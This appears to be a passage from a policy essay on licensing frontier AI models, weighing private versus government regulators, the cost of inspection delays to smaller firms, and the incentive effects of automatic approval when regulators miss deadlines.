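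The think tank FAI defends the FRONTIER Act's division of labour, in which specialists assess developers and the Commerce Department intervenes only when a catastrophe is imminent. This would leave most decisions to people who understand the technology. Bova and colleagues' model gives some support to private regulation. They find that when the risks of AI are uncertain, a market of private regulators is better than direct government regulation at reducing danger without holding back safe companies, though the government still has to monitor the industry closely.

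Delay could do as much damage as a bad test. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter article by amuseonx, describes a hypothetical industry in which only three firms are qualified to inspect and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage would work like a ban. If a model earns its money evenly over a year before a better one replaces it, a nine-month wait reduces the value of a pass from 1.25 to about 0.31, so even a developer certain to pass would not pay a fee of 1. A large company could survive the wait by selling its older models, but a new company might have nothing else to sell.

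A licence therefore seems most useful for a small number of very capable models that the regulator can test quickly, in areas where the tests measure the danger reasonably well. It should also cover powerful models that companies use only internally. To limit delays, the law could grant permission automatically if the regulator missed its deadline. But this would give non-compliant developers a reason to apply and hope for a backlog. In the illustration, the developer with a 60% chance of passing would apply if it expected the regulator to miss the deadline more than half the time.
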